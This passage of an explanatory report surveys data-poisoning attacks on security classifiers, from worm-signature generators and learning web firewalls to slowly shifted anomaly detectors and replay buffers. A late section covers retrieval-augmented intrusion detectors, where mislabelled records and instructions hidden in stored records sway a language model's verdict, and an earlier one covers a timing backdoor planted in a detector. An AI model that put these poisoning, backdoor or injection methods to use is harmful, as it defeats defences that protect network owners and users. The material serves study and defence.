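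The fakes disrupt Polygraph's clustering because each contains some random strings copied from the worm sample it accompanies. These strings are longer and rarer than the few bytes that all copies of the worm share, so Polygraph merges each sample with its own fake instead of with other copies of the worm. The resulting signature describes only that pair of flows, so it doesn't match the next copy of the worm, but it doesn't block ordinary traffic either.

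Attacking Bayes signatures requires a different method. The attacker picks a string that occurs in 5% to 20% of normal traffic, cuts it into overlapping pieces and puts many of these pieces in each fake. Polygraph scores each piece as a separate token. A harmless request that contains the original string contains all the pieces, so Polygraph counts the same evidence repeatedly.

In one of the signatures in the paper, the two bytes that identify the worm score 8.47. The attackers had cut up the string "shockwave-flash", which browsers with the Flash plug-in included in their requests. The part of the signature printed in the paper contains 11 pieces of that string, which score between 0.8 and 1.7 each and 15.6 in total. A request from an ordinary browser of the time therefore scored much higher than the two bytes that identify the worm.

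Polygraph's software wasn't public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They filled the innocuous pool with 100,459 web requests recorded on an academic network in late 2004, and measured false positives on that pool and on another 217,164 requests. They simulated a worm based on a known flaw in the Apache web server. In one test, the suspicious pool held ten worm samples and ten fakes. The highest threshold that still caught the worm also blocked 11.74% of the requests in the innocuous pool, and any higher threshold missed every copy of the worm.

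They also tested how often the attack defeated all three kinds of signature at once, since a defender could use whichever kind still worked. They used five worm samples and ran the attack 45 times with one pair of strings and 20 times with another. A Bayes signature counted as defeated if it caught the worm but blocked more than 1% of the innocuous pool. The other two kinds counted as defeated if no signature matched the worm.

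| Strings cut into pieces | Fakes per worm sample | Conjunction | Token-subsequence | Bayes | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Forwarded-For", "Modified-Since" | 1 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 100% | 44.4% |
| "Forwarded-For", "Modified-Since" | 2 | 88.9% | 73.3% | 100% | 62.2% |
| "Cache-Control", "Range: bytes" | 1 | 65% | 40% | 90% | 20% |
| "Cache-Control", "Range: bytes" | 2 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 85% |

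Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with a suspicious pool in which 80% of the flows were noise, meaning ordinary traffic that had entered by mistake. Deliberately constructed noise sometimes defeated it at 50%, or one fake flow per worm sample, although at that ratio the attack failed more often than it succeeded.

The false positives in this attack are less likely to deny service than one might expect from the figure of 11.74%. An owner who tested the signature on normal traffic would see the false positives and refuse to use it. The worm would then spread unchecked, which is the attacker's goal in Perdisci and colleagues' work. The attack is therefore a better example of an availability violation in the broad sense than in the narrow one. An owner is more likely to accept the signatures that the allergy attack produces.

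### Would better labels have stopped these attacks?

Newsome and colleagues thought noise injection was avoidable, because a labelling method such as taint analysis would reject the fakes, which exploit nothing. Perdisci and colleagues had left such methods out of their study because they considered them largely limited to worms that attack applications, and ineffective against worms such as Sasser that attack the operating system. They were also interested in systems that examine traffic at the edge of a network, where there is no server to observe.

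The red herring and correlated outlier attacks would work even if labels were perfect, so Newsome and colleagues recommended analysing what each part of a sample does, which lets a signature generator ignore strings that play no part in the exploit. They also called for learning algorithms with a proven limit on the number of mistakes. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) later proved lower bounds on how long any pattern-extracting generator takes to arrive at the right signature when an attacker supplies misleading samples. Redesigning the pattern extraction therefore cannot remove the problem entirely, but it can reduce it. Hamsa, a rival to Polygraph, missed 5% of worm copies under the randomised red herring attack that made Polygraph miss 70%.

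Automatic signature generators of this kind were not in wide use when these papers appeared, as Newsome and colleagues acknowledged, so the attacks had few real targets. The attacks are still good evidence about what the algorithms can learn from hostile data.

### Malware verdicts shared between vendors

Antivirus companies use large automated systems to classify files, and they share samples and verdicts with one another. VirusTotal, which Google has owned since 2012, runs submitted files through dozens of scanners and gives their makers access to the results. Sharing helps small vendors recognise malware they have never encountered. It also means that one company's false verdict can lead others to block a harmless file, so an attacker doesn't have to deceive each of them.

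In August 2015, a Reuters report by Joseph Menn, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, described allegations by two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based antivirus company. They said the company had secretly tried for years to make products from rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, block harmless files. According to them, engineers inserted malicious code into a common piece of legitimate software and submitted the altered file anonymously to VirusTotal. If a rival's automated system wrote a detection rule that was too broad, the rule would also match the clean original, and the rival's antivirus software would remove or disable a program its customers needed.

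Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign and said it had been a victim of similar attacks itself. The former employees were anonymous, and no public evidence has shown who was right.

The report contains better evidence that someone was doing this. Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had previously told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to induce false positives in their products. A Microsoft manager said that in March 2013 customers complained that the company's antivirus software had quarantined code for a printer. His team found that the code closely resembled a file Microsoft had already classified as malicious. Someone had made that file by adding bad code to the printer file. The team later found thousands of other good files altered in the same way. These files confirm that someone used the method, but they don't identify the attacker.

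In an experiment it presented in January 2010, Kaspersky created ten harmless files and had its own scanner report them to VirusTotal as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous. Kaspersky said it wanted to expose vendors copying each other's verdicts. The experiment involved only a few files, but it shows that some vendors were adopting labels without checking them. A classifier trained on such labels would learn the same mistake.

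These cases are closer than any of the worm experiments to the case of the merchant who wants a competitor's sales blocked. If the allegations were true, the attacker would benefit because false positives annoy the rival's customers and make them doubt its product. The owners of the blocked software, who had no part in the dispute, would also lose business.

The purpose of the attack is less obvious in the VirusTotal case from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. NIST includes this malware classification incident among its three real cases of poisoning. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's machine code, to generate many variants of one sample, and had uploaded them to VirusTotal within a short time. Many of the variants didn't run, but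 several vendors still classified them as members of the family.

Evading a scanner is much harder than poisoning its training data. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the greatest challenge in disguising malware is to change the file without breaking what it does. A poisoner can avoid this problem, because a file doesn't have to run to enter a training set. ATLAS doesn't report that the variants caused any scanner to block legitimate software. Classifiers trained on the variants may have learned irrelevant features of broken files, which could lead them to block harmless files or miss malware.

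Vendors also use clustering to sort large numbers of new samples into families before analysts examine them or write signatures. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014), Biggio, Rieck and colleagues attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by what it does when it runs. An attacker can create samples whose behaviour lies between two families, so that the tool merges the families. Biggio and colleagues found that a very small percentage of such samples could seriously disrupt the results.

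Their experiments measured the damage to the clusters, not the number of harmless files blocked. Whether the damage leads to false positives depends on what the vendor does next. Two unrelated malware families may have little in common except ordinary actions such as opening a file or contacting a server. A signature based on those actions would match many legitimate programs, so a vendor that tested it would probably discard it. Analysts would then have to separate the families by hand, and customers would wait longer for protection.

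### Firewalls that learn what to allow

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website before they reach the program that handles them. Most look for signatures of known attacks, but some also learn what normal requests look like and reject everything else. For example, the firewall might observe that visitors type only letters and digits in a username field, and then reject usernames that contain quotation marks. This stops many attempts to insert database commands through the field, including ones that no signature describes. Fortinet, F5, Imperva and Broadcom sell products that learn normal traffic in some form.

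*WAPP* (September 2026), a paper from the Cairo security company Cyshield and Coventry University's Egypt branch, tested the effect of hostile requests in the traffic that such a firewall learns from. The main test used the username field of Damn Vulnerable Web Application, a deliberately insecure program for security training. The researchers trained the firewall on 990 legitimate requests plus a varying number of hostile ones, then sent it ten attacks and 15 legitimate values that weren't in the training data.

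| Hostile share of training data | Approximate number of hostile requests | Attacks admitted |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

The figures for 0.2% and 0.5% are averages over three runs. The paper calls the result at 0.2% "Degraded" and the result at 0.5% "Broken", based on a score that combines the share of attacks admitted with the share of rules that admit at least one attack. For this test, the researchers switched off WAPP's filter for untrustworthy traffic, which is a defence.

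The attack needed so few requests because this learner doesn't weigh hostile examples against legitimate ones. A mail filter that has seen a word in 500 good messages needs a lot of contrary evidence to change its verdict. A firewall that permits every character it has observed can add the quotation mark to its list after a single request. Any attack that uses only permitted characters can then get through.

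The firewall rejected none of the 15 legitimate values at any level of poisoning. That is weak evidence by itself, because a firewall that wrongly rejected 10% of legitimate values would still have about a one in five chance of accepting all 15. In the same study, the firewall also rejected none of 15 legitimate values for a free-text comment field, but it rejected 13 of 50 in a separate test. An earlier trial on a username field is stronger evidence, because the firewall still accepted all 200 legitimate values after eight hostile requests among 808 had caused it to admit 90% of attacks.

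The absence of false positives also follows from how the firewall learns. It learns what to allow, so if it permits every character it has seen, more examples can only lengthen the list, and a legitimate request that passed before will still pass. The attacker's data therefore causes false negatives, which are an integrity violation in the narrow scheme. Autograph learns what to block, so a pattern added by an attacker can only increase what it refuses. A spam filter learns both classes, so an attacker can cause either kind of error.

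The attack depends on hostile requests getting past any signature rules the firewall already uses, because blocked requests don't enter the training data. WAPP's researchers assumed that the requests had got past these rules. A separate test of the OWASP Core Rule Set, a widely used collection of signatures, gives this assumption some support. At the rule set's recommended setting, 5 of 11 attempts to bypass it succeeded, but all five attempts that used database commands failed. All these results come from three test applications, not from a live business website.

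An attacker can get through some fields without poisoning the training data. Even with clean training data, the firewall admitted 30% of attacks through the free-text comment field, because ordinary comments contain much of the same punctuation as attack code. Poisoning helps the attacker most where legitimate input has a narrow, predictable form.

A more cautious learner could bring back the availability problem. One of WAPP's safeguards permits a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values observed in a field. Suppose an airline's website has recorded 1,000 booking references, all with a hyphen. An attacker who submits 112 references without one reduces the hyphen's share to 89.9%, and the firewall would reject every genuine booking. WAPP learns only from successful requests, so the attacker would first have to get the website to respond normally to the ones without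 hyphens. WAPP's poisoning tests measured whether attackers could add to the list of permitted input, so they don't show how easily attackers could remove something from it.

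## How do attackers exploit repeated retraining over time?

An attacker who sends an airline's website 112 malformed booking references in one afternoon may alert an administrator. If the firewall keeps learning, the attacker can instead send them in batches over several months. Each batch only has to slightly shift what the firewall treats as normal, and the next batch builds on that shift.

### The repeated game

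The security game described earlier has a single round, in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker chooses the data. Barreno and colleagues also consider a repeated version, in which each player tries to minimise the total cost over all rounds and knows everything that happened in the earlier ones. With a filter that retrains weekly, a round goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker sends mail, traffic or files.
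2. The current filter judges them, and the owner adds some or all of them to the training data.
3. The owner retrains the filter.
4. The attacker tests what the new filter accepts and plans the next batch. The owner looks at error rates and complaints, and may change the filter's settings.

An attacker whose first batch has no effect loses little and can try again the following week, much as spammers kept trying to skew Gmail's filter. Repetition also helps an attacker get past checks that compare the present with the recent past. Suppose an owner investigates whenever traffic on a link rises by more than 10% in a week. Doubling the traffic at once would trigger this check, but an attacker who added 5% a week could almost double it in 14 weeks without triggering the check, because each previous week's traffic would already include the earlier additions. Comparing every week with a fixed week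 in January would expose the attack, but it would also flag a business that was just growing.

The defender can learn from earlier rounds too. Barreno and colleagues suggest running several classifiers, which they call experts, and giving more weight to those that have done well so far. The measure of success is regret, the difference between the combined classifier's losses and those of the best single expert in hindsight. For some versions of the game, certain weighting methods bring the average regret per round toward zero as the rounds continue, whatever the attacker does. But this guarantee is only relative to the best expert, which may still perform badly if all the experts relearn from the same poisoned traffic.

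### Moving the centre of an anomaly detector

The effect of retraining is easiest to calculate for a detector that treats each input as a point in space and accepts it if it is close enough to the average of past inputs. For a web request, the coordinates might be its length and its share of punctuation marks. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) analyses this detector mathematically as a simple learning game. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how quickly an attacker can move the average.

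Let *c* be the mean of the *n* training points and *r* a fixed radius. The detector accepts a point *x* if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

The attacker wants the detector to accept a point outside this region, such as a request that carries an exploit. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the training data, and can add points but not change existing ones. They argue that this knowledge is fairly easy to get, because anyone who can watch the traffic to the protected application has roughly the same data as the detector.

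The attacker does best by placing each new point on the line from the centre to the target, exactly at the edge of the accepted region. The detector would reject a point further out, and a point closer in would move the mean less. If the detector keeps all its past data and updates the mean after every point, the first addition moves the mean by *r*/(*n* + 1), the second by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* points, the centre has moved by a distance, measured in radii, of

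d = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≈ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for *i* gives the number of points that the attacker needs:

i ≈ n(e^d − 1)

Kloft and Laskov credit this result to Nelson and Joseph (2006). With 1,000 points in the original training set, an attacker needs about 1,700 points to move the centre by one radius and about 147,000 to move it by five. The number rises so steeply because each new point is averaged with a growing number of old ones, including the attacker's own.

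The formula assumes an update after every point. A weekly update is harder on the attacker, because every point in a batch has to lie within one radius of the same centre. However many points the attacker sends, a single retraining therefore can't move the centre by a full radius. If each of *T* retrainings moves it by the same distance, which is the cheapest plan, the total is

i = n[(1 − d/T)^(−T) − 1]

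For a shift of five radii and an original training set of 1,000, the number of retrainings makes an enormous difference.

| Number of retrainings | Attack points needed |
|---|---:|
| 5 or fewer | Impossible |
| 6 | 46.7 million |
| 10 | 1.02 million |
| 52 | 191,000 |
| After every point | 147,000 |

When a model is retrained weekly, an attacker who can wait a year needs less than a fifth of the poisoned points needed to finish the attack in ten weeks. Waiting longer than a year gains little.

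### Why forgetting old data helps the attacker

A detector that keeps all its training data adapts more and more slowly to drift, so many detectors use only a fixed number of recent points. But discarding old data also removes what limited the effect of each attack point. Kloft and Laskov consider a detector that merges each new point into the mean with a constant weight of 1/*n*. Every attack point then moves the centre by the same distance, so the attacker needs only *nd* points to move it *d* radii. With *n* = 1,000, moving the centre five radii takes 5,000 points, compared with 147,000 if the detector keeps all its data.

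Dropping the oldest point each time is more common in practice, and it makes the attack even faster. At the start, each new attack point replaces an honest one that lies far behind it, so the mean moves by more than 1/*n* of a radius. The last column of the table is calculated from this rule, assuming that the attacker supplies all the new data.

| Shift in radii | Keeps all data | Constant weight | Drops the oldest point |
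|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 | 2,700 |

Dropping a random point gives, on average, the same result as constant weighting. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point closest to the new one, which should preserve more variety in the data. In their simulation of 500 attack points against a window of 100, the centre still moved at a steady rate. When the data had many coordinates, this rule was even less secure than constant weighting. They suggest a large window as a compromise. A larger window slows the attack in proportion to the window's size, but it also slows the response to real change.

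An attacker rarely supplies all the new data, though. Let ν be the attacker's share, and suppose that the honest points average out at the original centre. When the centre is *d* radii away from there, an attack point pushes it forward by 1/*n* of a radius and an honest point pulls it back by *d*/*n* on average. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)*d*, so the centre settles at

d = ν / (1 − ν)

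An attacker who supplies 10% of the new points can move the centre by at most 0.11 radii. To move it by one radius, the attacker must supply half of all new points, and to move it by five, 83%. With a window of 1,000 points, an attacker with a 10% share covers 95% of the possible distance after about 3,300 new points, and further months of poisoning move the centre very little.

This limit depends on the detector learning from every honest point, even those it would now reject. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial and later drop it. They find that the attacker's gain still has a strict upper bound if the owner also limits the false-positive rate, for instance by stopping learning when false alarms rise.

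### The boiling frog on a backbone network

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested slow poisoning on the backbone-traffic detector mentioned earlier, which uses principal component analysis. They used recorded traffic from Abilene, the backbone of the Internet2 research network, which had 12 sites where traffic entered and left. The detector used traffic volumes on 54 links, averaged over five-minute intervals, which gave 2,016 sets of measurements a week.

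The detector keeps the four directions that account for most of the variation and splits each set of measurements, *y*, into a part that lies along them and a remainder, *y*ₐ. It raises an alarm if

‖yₐ‖² > Q

where *Q* is a threshold calculated from past remainders. Each week's detector learns from the previous week's traffic, after the removal of anything the previous detector flagged.

Before flooding a victim with traffic that crosses the network from one site to another, the attacker sends junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The amount of chaff has to vary, because principal component analysis captures variation. The chaff turns one of the four directions towards the route, so the later flood resembles ordinary variation. To send the chaff, the attacker must control a router or some customers' machines at the site where the flood will enter.

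The attackers in the study differed in what they knew. The least informed added chaff at random times. A better-informed attacker could measure the traffic entering at one site and added the most chaff when that traffic was already heavy, which worked better. To find the limits of the method, the researchers also modelled an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, though they considered this unrealistic.

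In the boiling-frog version, the attacker increases the chaff gradually over several weeks. The name comes from the folk tale that a frog will stay in a pot if the water is heated slowly enough. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports the following results.

| Poisoning | Added traffic on the route | Chance that the detector misses the flood |
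|---|---|---:|
| None | None | 4% |
| One week | 4% on average | 8% |
| One week | 10% on average | 24% |
| Three weeks | Growing by 5% a week | 50% |

Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% by the third week, so the last two rows differ in the amount of chaff as well as in duration. *ANTIDOTE*, a fuller paper by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), compares the two approaches directly. The boiling frog method raised the share of missed attacks as high as the one-week methods did, using far less chaff but taking longer. Each week's poisoned detector accepts a little more chaff as normal, so the larger amount added the following week also gets into the training data.

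The paper proposes a replacement detector, also called ANTIDOTE. Ordinary principal component analysis maximises variance, which gives extreme values great weight because it squares each measurement's distance from the mean. ANTIDOTE instead uses an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID, that maximises the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the measurements from their own median. The readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a variance of 2 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, the variance rises to about 1,254, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. A median gives this protection only while the attacker affects fewer than half of the values.

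ANTIDOTE also changes how the threshold is calculated. The original detector models its errors with a bell curve, but the researchers observed more large errors than a bell curve predicts, so they used a Laplace distribution, which allows for more of them. They report that ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original on clean traffic and much better under poisoning, for nearly every route across the network. With moderate amounts of chaff, the original came close to guessing at random, and giving it more than four directions didn't help.

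The success of slow poisoning depends on the detector and on the data. Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, presented a similar attack as a limitation of anomaly detection in network coordinate systems, which computers use to estimate the delays between them. By contrast, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, concluded that autoencoder detectors for industrial plants resist poisoning better than detectors in other fields, even when their owners keep retraining them. In the same year, however, they and Battista Biggio published the successful step-by-step attack on such detectors described earlier. Physical processes may limit what an attacker can do, but they do not always prevent poisoning.

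### From missed intrusions to blocked traffic

The attackers in these studies want a detector to miss something, so their attacks violate its integrity. Kloft and Laskov classify their own attack this way, and Rubinstein and colleagues left poisoning that raises the false-positive rate to future work. These attacks still affect availability, because the region of data that the detector accepts has a fixed size, and moving it towards the attacker's target also moves it away from honest users' data.

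Suppose every honest input lies within one radius of the original centre. Once the centre has moved by more than two radii, the detector rejects them all. With a window of 1,000 points that drops its oldest point, an attacker who supplies all the new data needs about 1,200 points to move the centre that far, compared with 2,700 to reach a target five radii away. An attacker who only wants honest inputs rejected can move the centre in any direction, whereas an intruder has to move it towards one particular exploit.

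The attack gets easier if the detector learns only from inputs that it accepts. For example, a detector might judge web requests by their size. Honest requests are spread evenly between 400 and 600 bytes, and the detector accepts any request within 100 bytes of the mean size in its training data, which starts at 500. The attacker sends requests at the upper edge of the range it currently accepts. As the mean rises, the detector starts to reject the smallest honest requests. These no longer enter the training data, so they can't pull the mean back down, and it rises further. The table shows how many honest requests the detector ends up blocking, depending on whether the owner finds the rejected honest requests and puts them back into training.

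| Attacker's share of all requests | Blocked if the detector learns from all honest requests | Blocked if it learns only from accepted requests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 10% | 6% | 13% |
| 15% | 9% | 23% |
| 25% | 17% | 100% |

If the detector learns only from what it accepts, the mean never settles once the attacker's share exceeds 20%. At 25%, with a window of 1,000, the detector blocks every honest request after about 19,000 requests, about 4,800 of them from the attacker. The attacker can then stop, because the detector now accepts only requests larger than 600 bytes. No honest request can enter its training data, so it will keep blocking them until somebody resets it.

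Real traffic has more dimensions and is less neatly distributed, so these percentages won't carry over to a commercial product. The smaller losses are more worrying, because an owner would soon discover a complete outage but may not notice a loss of 6% or 13%. Testing the detector on its recent training data won't reveal the cause either, because the detector has already accepted those requests.

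Mail filters can reinforce their own mistakes in a similar way. In the earlier SpamBayes example, 100 attack messages raised the score of a word that appeared in ten legitimate messages from 0.05 to 0.90. Suppose the office then receives another 120 legitimate messages containing the word, and no other new mail. If staff label the messages correctly, the word's score falls to 0.44, which the filter treats as neutral. If the filter marks all 120 as spam and trains on its own labels, the score rises to 0.95 even though the attacker has sent nothing more.

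If an intrusion detector raises alerts but doesn't block traffic, false alarms do harm by eroding its users' trust. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, a very good detector produced 20 true alarms and 10 false ones a day. If an attacker could make the false alarms grow by 20% a week, there would be 12 a day after one week, about 21 after four and more than 1,100 after half a year. The share of alarms that are false would rise from a third to 98%, though the detector wouldn't obviously break in any single week. Nobody has demonstrated this attack on a working detector, so the growth rate is only an illustration.

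The owner's natural responses may make things worse. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also hides real intrusions. Retraining on the latest data adds more of the attacker's examples. Restoring last week's version works after a sudden attack but not after a slow one, because that version is poisoned too. Going back six months would probably remove the poison, but the detector would also lose what it had learned since then about new software and new attacks. Kloft and Laskov analyse a safeguard that halts learning when false alarms rise, but an attacker who can cause enough false alarms can use it to keep the detector from adapting.

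### Replay buffers

When a detector retrains on a moving window of recent data, poisoned examples eventually drop out of the window. Some newer detectors also keep a small set of old examples and reuse it at every update, so poison that gets into this set can last longer.

A neural network trained only on new attacks tends to lose its ability to recognise old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on the full history would avoid this but takes a lot of time and computation. Continual learning is meant to update a model without either problem. One method is to train on new examples mixed with a sample of old ones kept in a replay buffer.

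In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) built such a detector and then attacked its buffer. They used a public benchmark of about 1.1 million network flows, 77% of them benign and the rest from seven types of attack. The detector learned two classes at a time in four stages. After each stage, it stored between 1% and 10% of the training flows from each class in the buffer. With the buffer intact, it classified 99.95% of the test flows correctly after the last stage.

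In the first attack, the researchers gave every stored flow a wrong label. Accuracy fell to 0.53%, even with the smallest buffer, which held 1% of the training flows. Since benign flows make up 77% of the test data, the detector must have labeled more than 99% of them as attacks. An intrusion prevention system that acted on those labels would cut off nearly all legitimate traffic, so this is an availability violation in both senses.

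The same model with no buffer scored 0.52%, so the attack did little more than cancel the buffer's benefit. The test was also unusually harsh, because benign traffic appeared only in the first stage and the model had three more stages to forget it. Ariffin and colleagues consider this unrealistic and propose a test with benign traffic at every stage. In that test, the model without a buffer finished at 77%, roughly the score it would get by labelling everything benign. They didn't repeat the attack under those conditions, where the damage might be quite different.

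The researchers point out that an attacker who corrupts the buffer once can influence all later training, but their experiment did not measure the effect of a single corruption. They changed the labels again each time the detector rebuilt its buffer, so they measured the effect of a repeated attack. They also assumed that the attacker could write to the stored examples directly, for instance by breaking into the system that holds them. Such an attacker is in a much stronger position than one who can only send traffic.

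The researchers also planted a backdoor by altering the timing of packets in some stored flows and labelling these flows benign. The detector then let through attack traffic with the same timing, while its overall accuracy stayed above 97%. In six of nine measurements, the estimated success rate was between 95% and 100%. The other three estimates were between 150% and 220%, which is impossible for a success rate; the researchers attribute this to their estimation method. An owner who watched only accuracy would notice the wrong labels immediately but probably miss the backdoor.

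### Detectors that look up past cases

Some recent detectors can change their verdicts without retraining. They use a design called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the detector stores past traffic records, looks up those most similar to a new flow, and gives them to a large language model, which classifies the flow and explains its decision. The store grows as new records arrive, perhaps from threat-intelligence feeds or other organisations. An attacker who can influence one of these sources can add poisoned records, which can take effect as soon as they are in the store.

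Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, tested this with a store of about 2,000 records, letting the attacker control between 1% and 30% of it. The attacker adds records of real attacks, changing only their label to "benign". The detector therefore still retrieves them whenever a similar attack arrives, and gives the language model records that label such traffic as harmless.

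Apurba and colleagues' main defence checks whether a record resembles others with the same label. If a record labelled benign looks more like an attack, the system moves it down the list of search results. With this and two further checks, the detector regained all of its unpoisoned performance when 1% of the store was poisoned, and 57% when 30% was poisoned. But the detector was weak even without poisoning. It scored 0.270 on a measure that weights every class equally and has a maximum of 1, while XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, scored 0.678 on the same flows. They therefore recommend using their system alongside a conventional classifier.

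Unlike older filters, the language model is also vulnerable to instructions hidden in a stored record to give a particular verdict. These instructions changed the verdict in 35% to 55% of cases when the model read a single record, but in only 0.6% to 2.4% when it read several.

Both attacks on the store are meant to cause missed intrusions, but reversing the labels would turn the first into an attack on availability. An attacker could add records that resemble a competitor's orders and label them as exploits. In Apurba and colleagues' design, another component blocks traffic classified as an exploit, although a person can override it. They did not test this attack, but their label check should help against it, since a record of ordinary traffic would look out of place among real exploits.

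A store is easier to repair than a trained model because deleting a poisoned record ends its influence at once. But the owner has to find the record first, and the defence in this study only ranks suspicious records lower, which leaves them in the store for every later search.

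## How much training data must an attacker control?

Apurba and colleagues let their attacker control up to 30% of the detector's stored records. Nelson and colleagues spoiled a spam filter by controlling 1% of its training mail, and a 2025 attack on language models needed less than 0.0002% of the training text. These amounts differ partly because the attackers had different aims and the systems learn in different ways. One limit, however, holds for every learning algorithm.

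### What no learner can guarantee

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a paper first presented in 1988, asked how much hostile data a learner can tolerate. In their model, the learner requests examples of each class. With probability β, an attacker answers the request and can supply anything at all. The attacker knows the correct rule and the state of the algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. The learner succeeds if it finds a rule that misjudges less than a share ε of the honest inputs in each class, so its false-positive and false-negative rates must both be below ε. Kearns and Li proved that, under very weak conditions, no algorithm can guarantee this if

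β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

An owner who wants both error rates below 10% therefore needs the attacker's share to stay below 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1%. For error rates below 1%, the limit is 0.01 / 1.01, or about 0.99%. Collecting more examples or buying faster computers doesn't raise either limit.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose an office receives advertisements, which are always spam, and staff memos, which are always legitimate. It also receives invoices and delivery notices. One of these two types is always fake and the other always genuine, but the filter doesn't know which. The fakes make up 10% of the honest spam examples, and the genuine ones make up 10% of the honest legitimate examples. The attacker adds 100 examples to each class, and the training set looks like this:

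| | Labelled spam | Labelled legitimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Advertisements | 900 | 0 |
| Staff memos | 0 | 900 |
| Invoices | 100 | 100 |
| Delivery notices | 100 | 100 |

If the invoices are fake, the attacker supplied the 200 examples in which invoices are labelled legitimate and delivery notices are labelled spam. If the delivery notices are fake, the attacker supplied the other 200 examples, which have the opposite labels. The two cases can't be told apart from the table. A filter that blocks invoices and lets delivery notices through makes no errors in the first case but misclassifies 10% of each class in the second. The attacker needed 200 of the 2,200 examples, or 9.1%.

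The theorem rules out a guarantee on both error rates together, but the owner still has some choice about which errors to accept. In this example, an owner who cares most about availability can deliver both invoices and delivery notices, which protects all the legitimate mail but lets 10% of the spam through.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that a learner can also halve the error that is unavoidable for a fixed rule if its final rule makes some decisions at random. In the example, tossing a coin for each invoice and delivery notice would reduce the error from 10% to 5% on average.

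Below the limit, learning is possible but can require a lot of data. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that the number of examples needed grows at least roughly with ε/Δ², where ε is the error the learner aims for and Δ is the gap between the attacker's share and the limit. Halving a small gap therefore about quadruples this number. Kearns and Li found that a learner with enough examples can reach error ε if the attacker's share is below ε/4, so an error of 10% is achievable if the share is below 2.5%. The learner has to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples, and finding that rule may take impractically long.

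These results describe the best possible learner facing the worst possible data, so they don't predict how much damage an attack will do to a particular filter. With 1% poisoning, the limit implies an unavoidable error of only about 1% for a fixed rule, but SpamBayes misclassified 36% of its legitimate mail, mostly because of the way it learns.

### Learning from normal data alone

Many anomaly detectors and learning firewalls are trained only on examples of normal activity. Kearns and Li proved that learners with examples of just one class tolerate much less poisoning. For example, a rule might require several conditions to hold, chosen from *n* yes-or-no features. A learner trained only on inputs that satisfy the rule can tolerate an attacker controlling less than ε/(*n* − 1) of the training data, where ε is the target error. With 100 features and a target error of 10%, that limit is about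 0.1%, compared with the general limit of 9.1%.

Suppose a website receives 99 equally rare types of legitimate request, which together make up 10% of its normal traffic. An attacker has an exploit that belongs to a hundredth type and submits it during the training period as often as each of the others, so that it makes up about 0.1% of the data. The detector has no examples of attacks to compare the 100 types with. Accepting them all lets the exploit in, while rejecting them all blocks 10% of legitimate requests.

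### Label flipping

Label flipping is the simplest way to poison a classifier, but it does little harm if the attacker flips labels at random. If an attacker randomly mislabels one in ten training messages, nine out of ten messages of each common type, such as invoices, still have the right label, so the classifier still learns mostly from correct labels. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) summarises theory showing that many efficient learning algorithms can reach any desired accuracy despite random mislabelling, provided that the rate stays clearly below half. When an adversary chooses the errors, the error rate essentially cannot fall below the share of bad examples.

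An attacker therefore does better to concentrate the wrong labels on a few kinds of mail. In the example above, all 200 of the attacker's examples concerned invoices and delivery notices, and there were only as many honest examples on those subjects. If the attacker had spread the 200 over all the mail, the honest examples could have outweighed them.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

An attacker who can also choose the content of the poisoned examples has far more options, and can search them systematically. The search has two levels, because the attacker has to predict which model the defender will end up with after training:

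maximise L(V, w*) over P, where w* minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

As in the formula for the attack on the industrial detector, D is the clean training data, P is the poison and *w* is the set of model parameters. V is a separate set of clean examples, and *L* is the loss, which grows with the model's mistakes. The defender chooses *w* to make the loss on D and P together as small as possible. The attacker chooses P so that the resulting model does as badly as possible on V. A typical attack starts with a few ordinary examples, perhaps with the wrong labels, and alternates between training the model and adjusting the examples to increase its loss on V.

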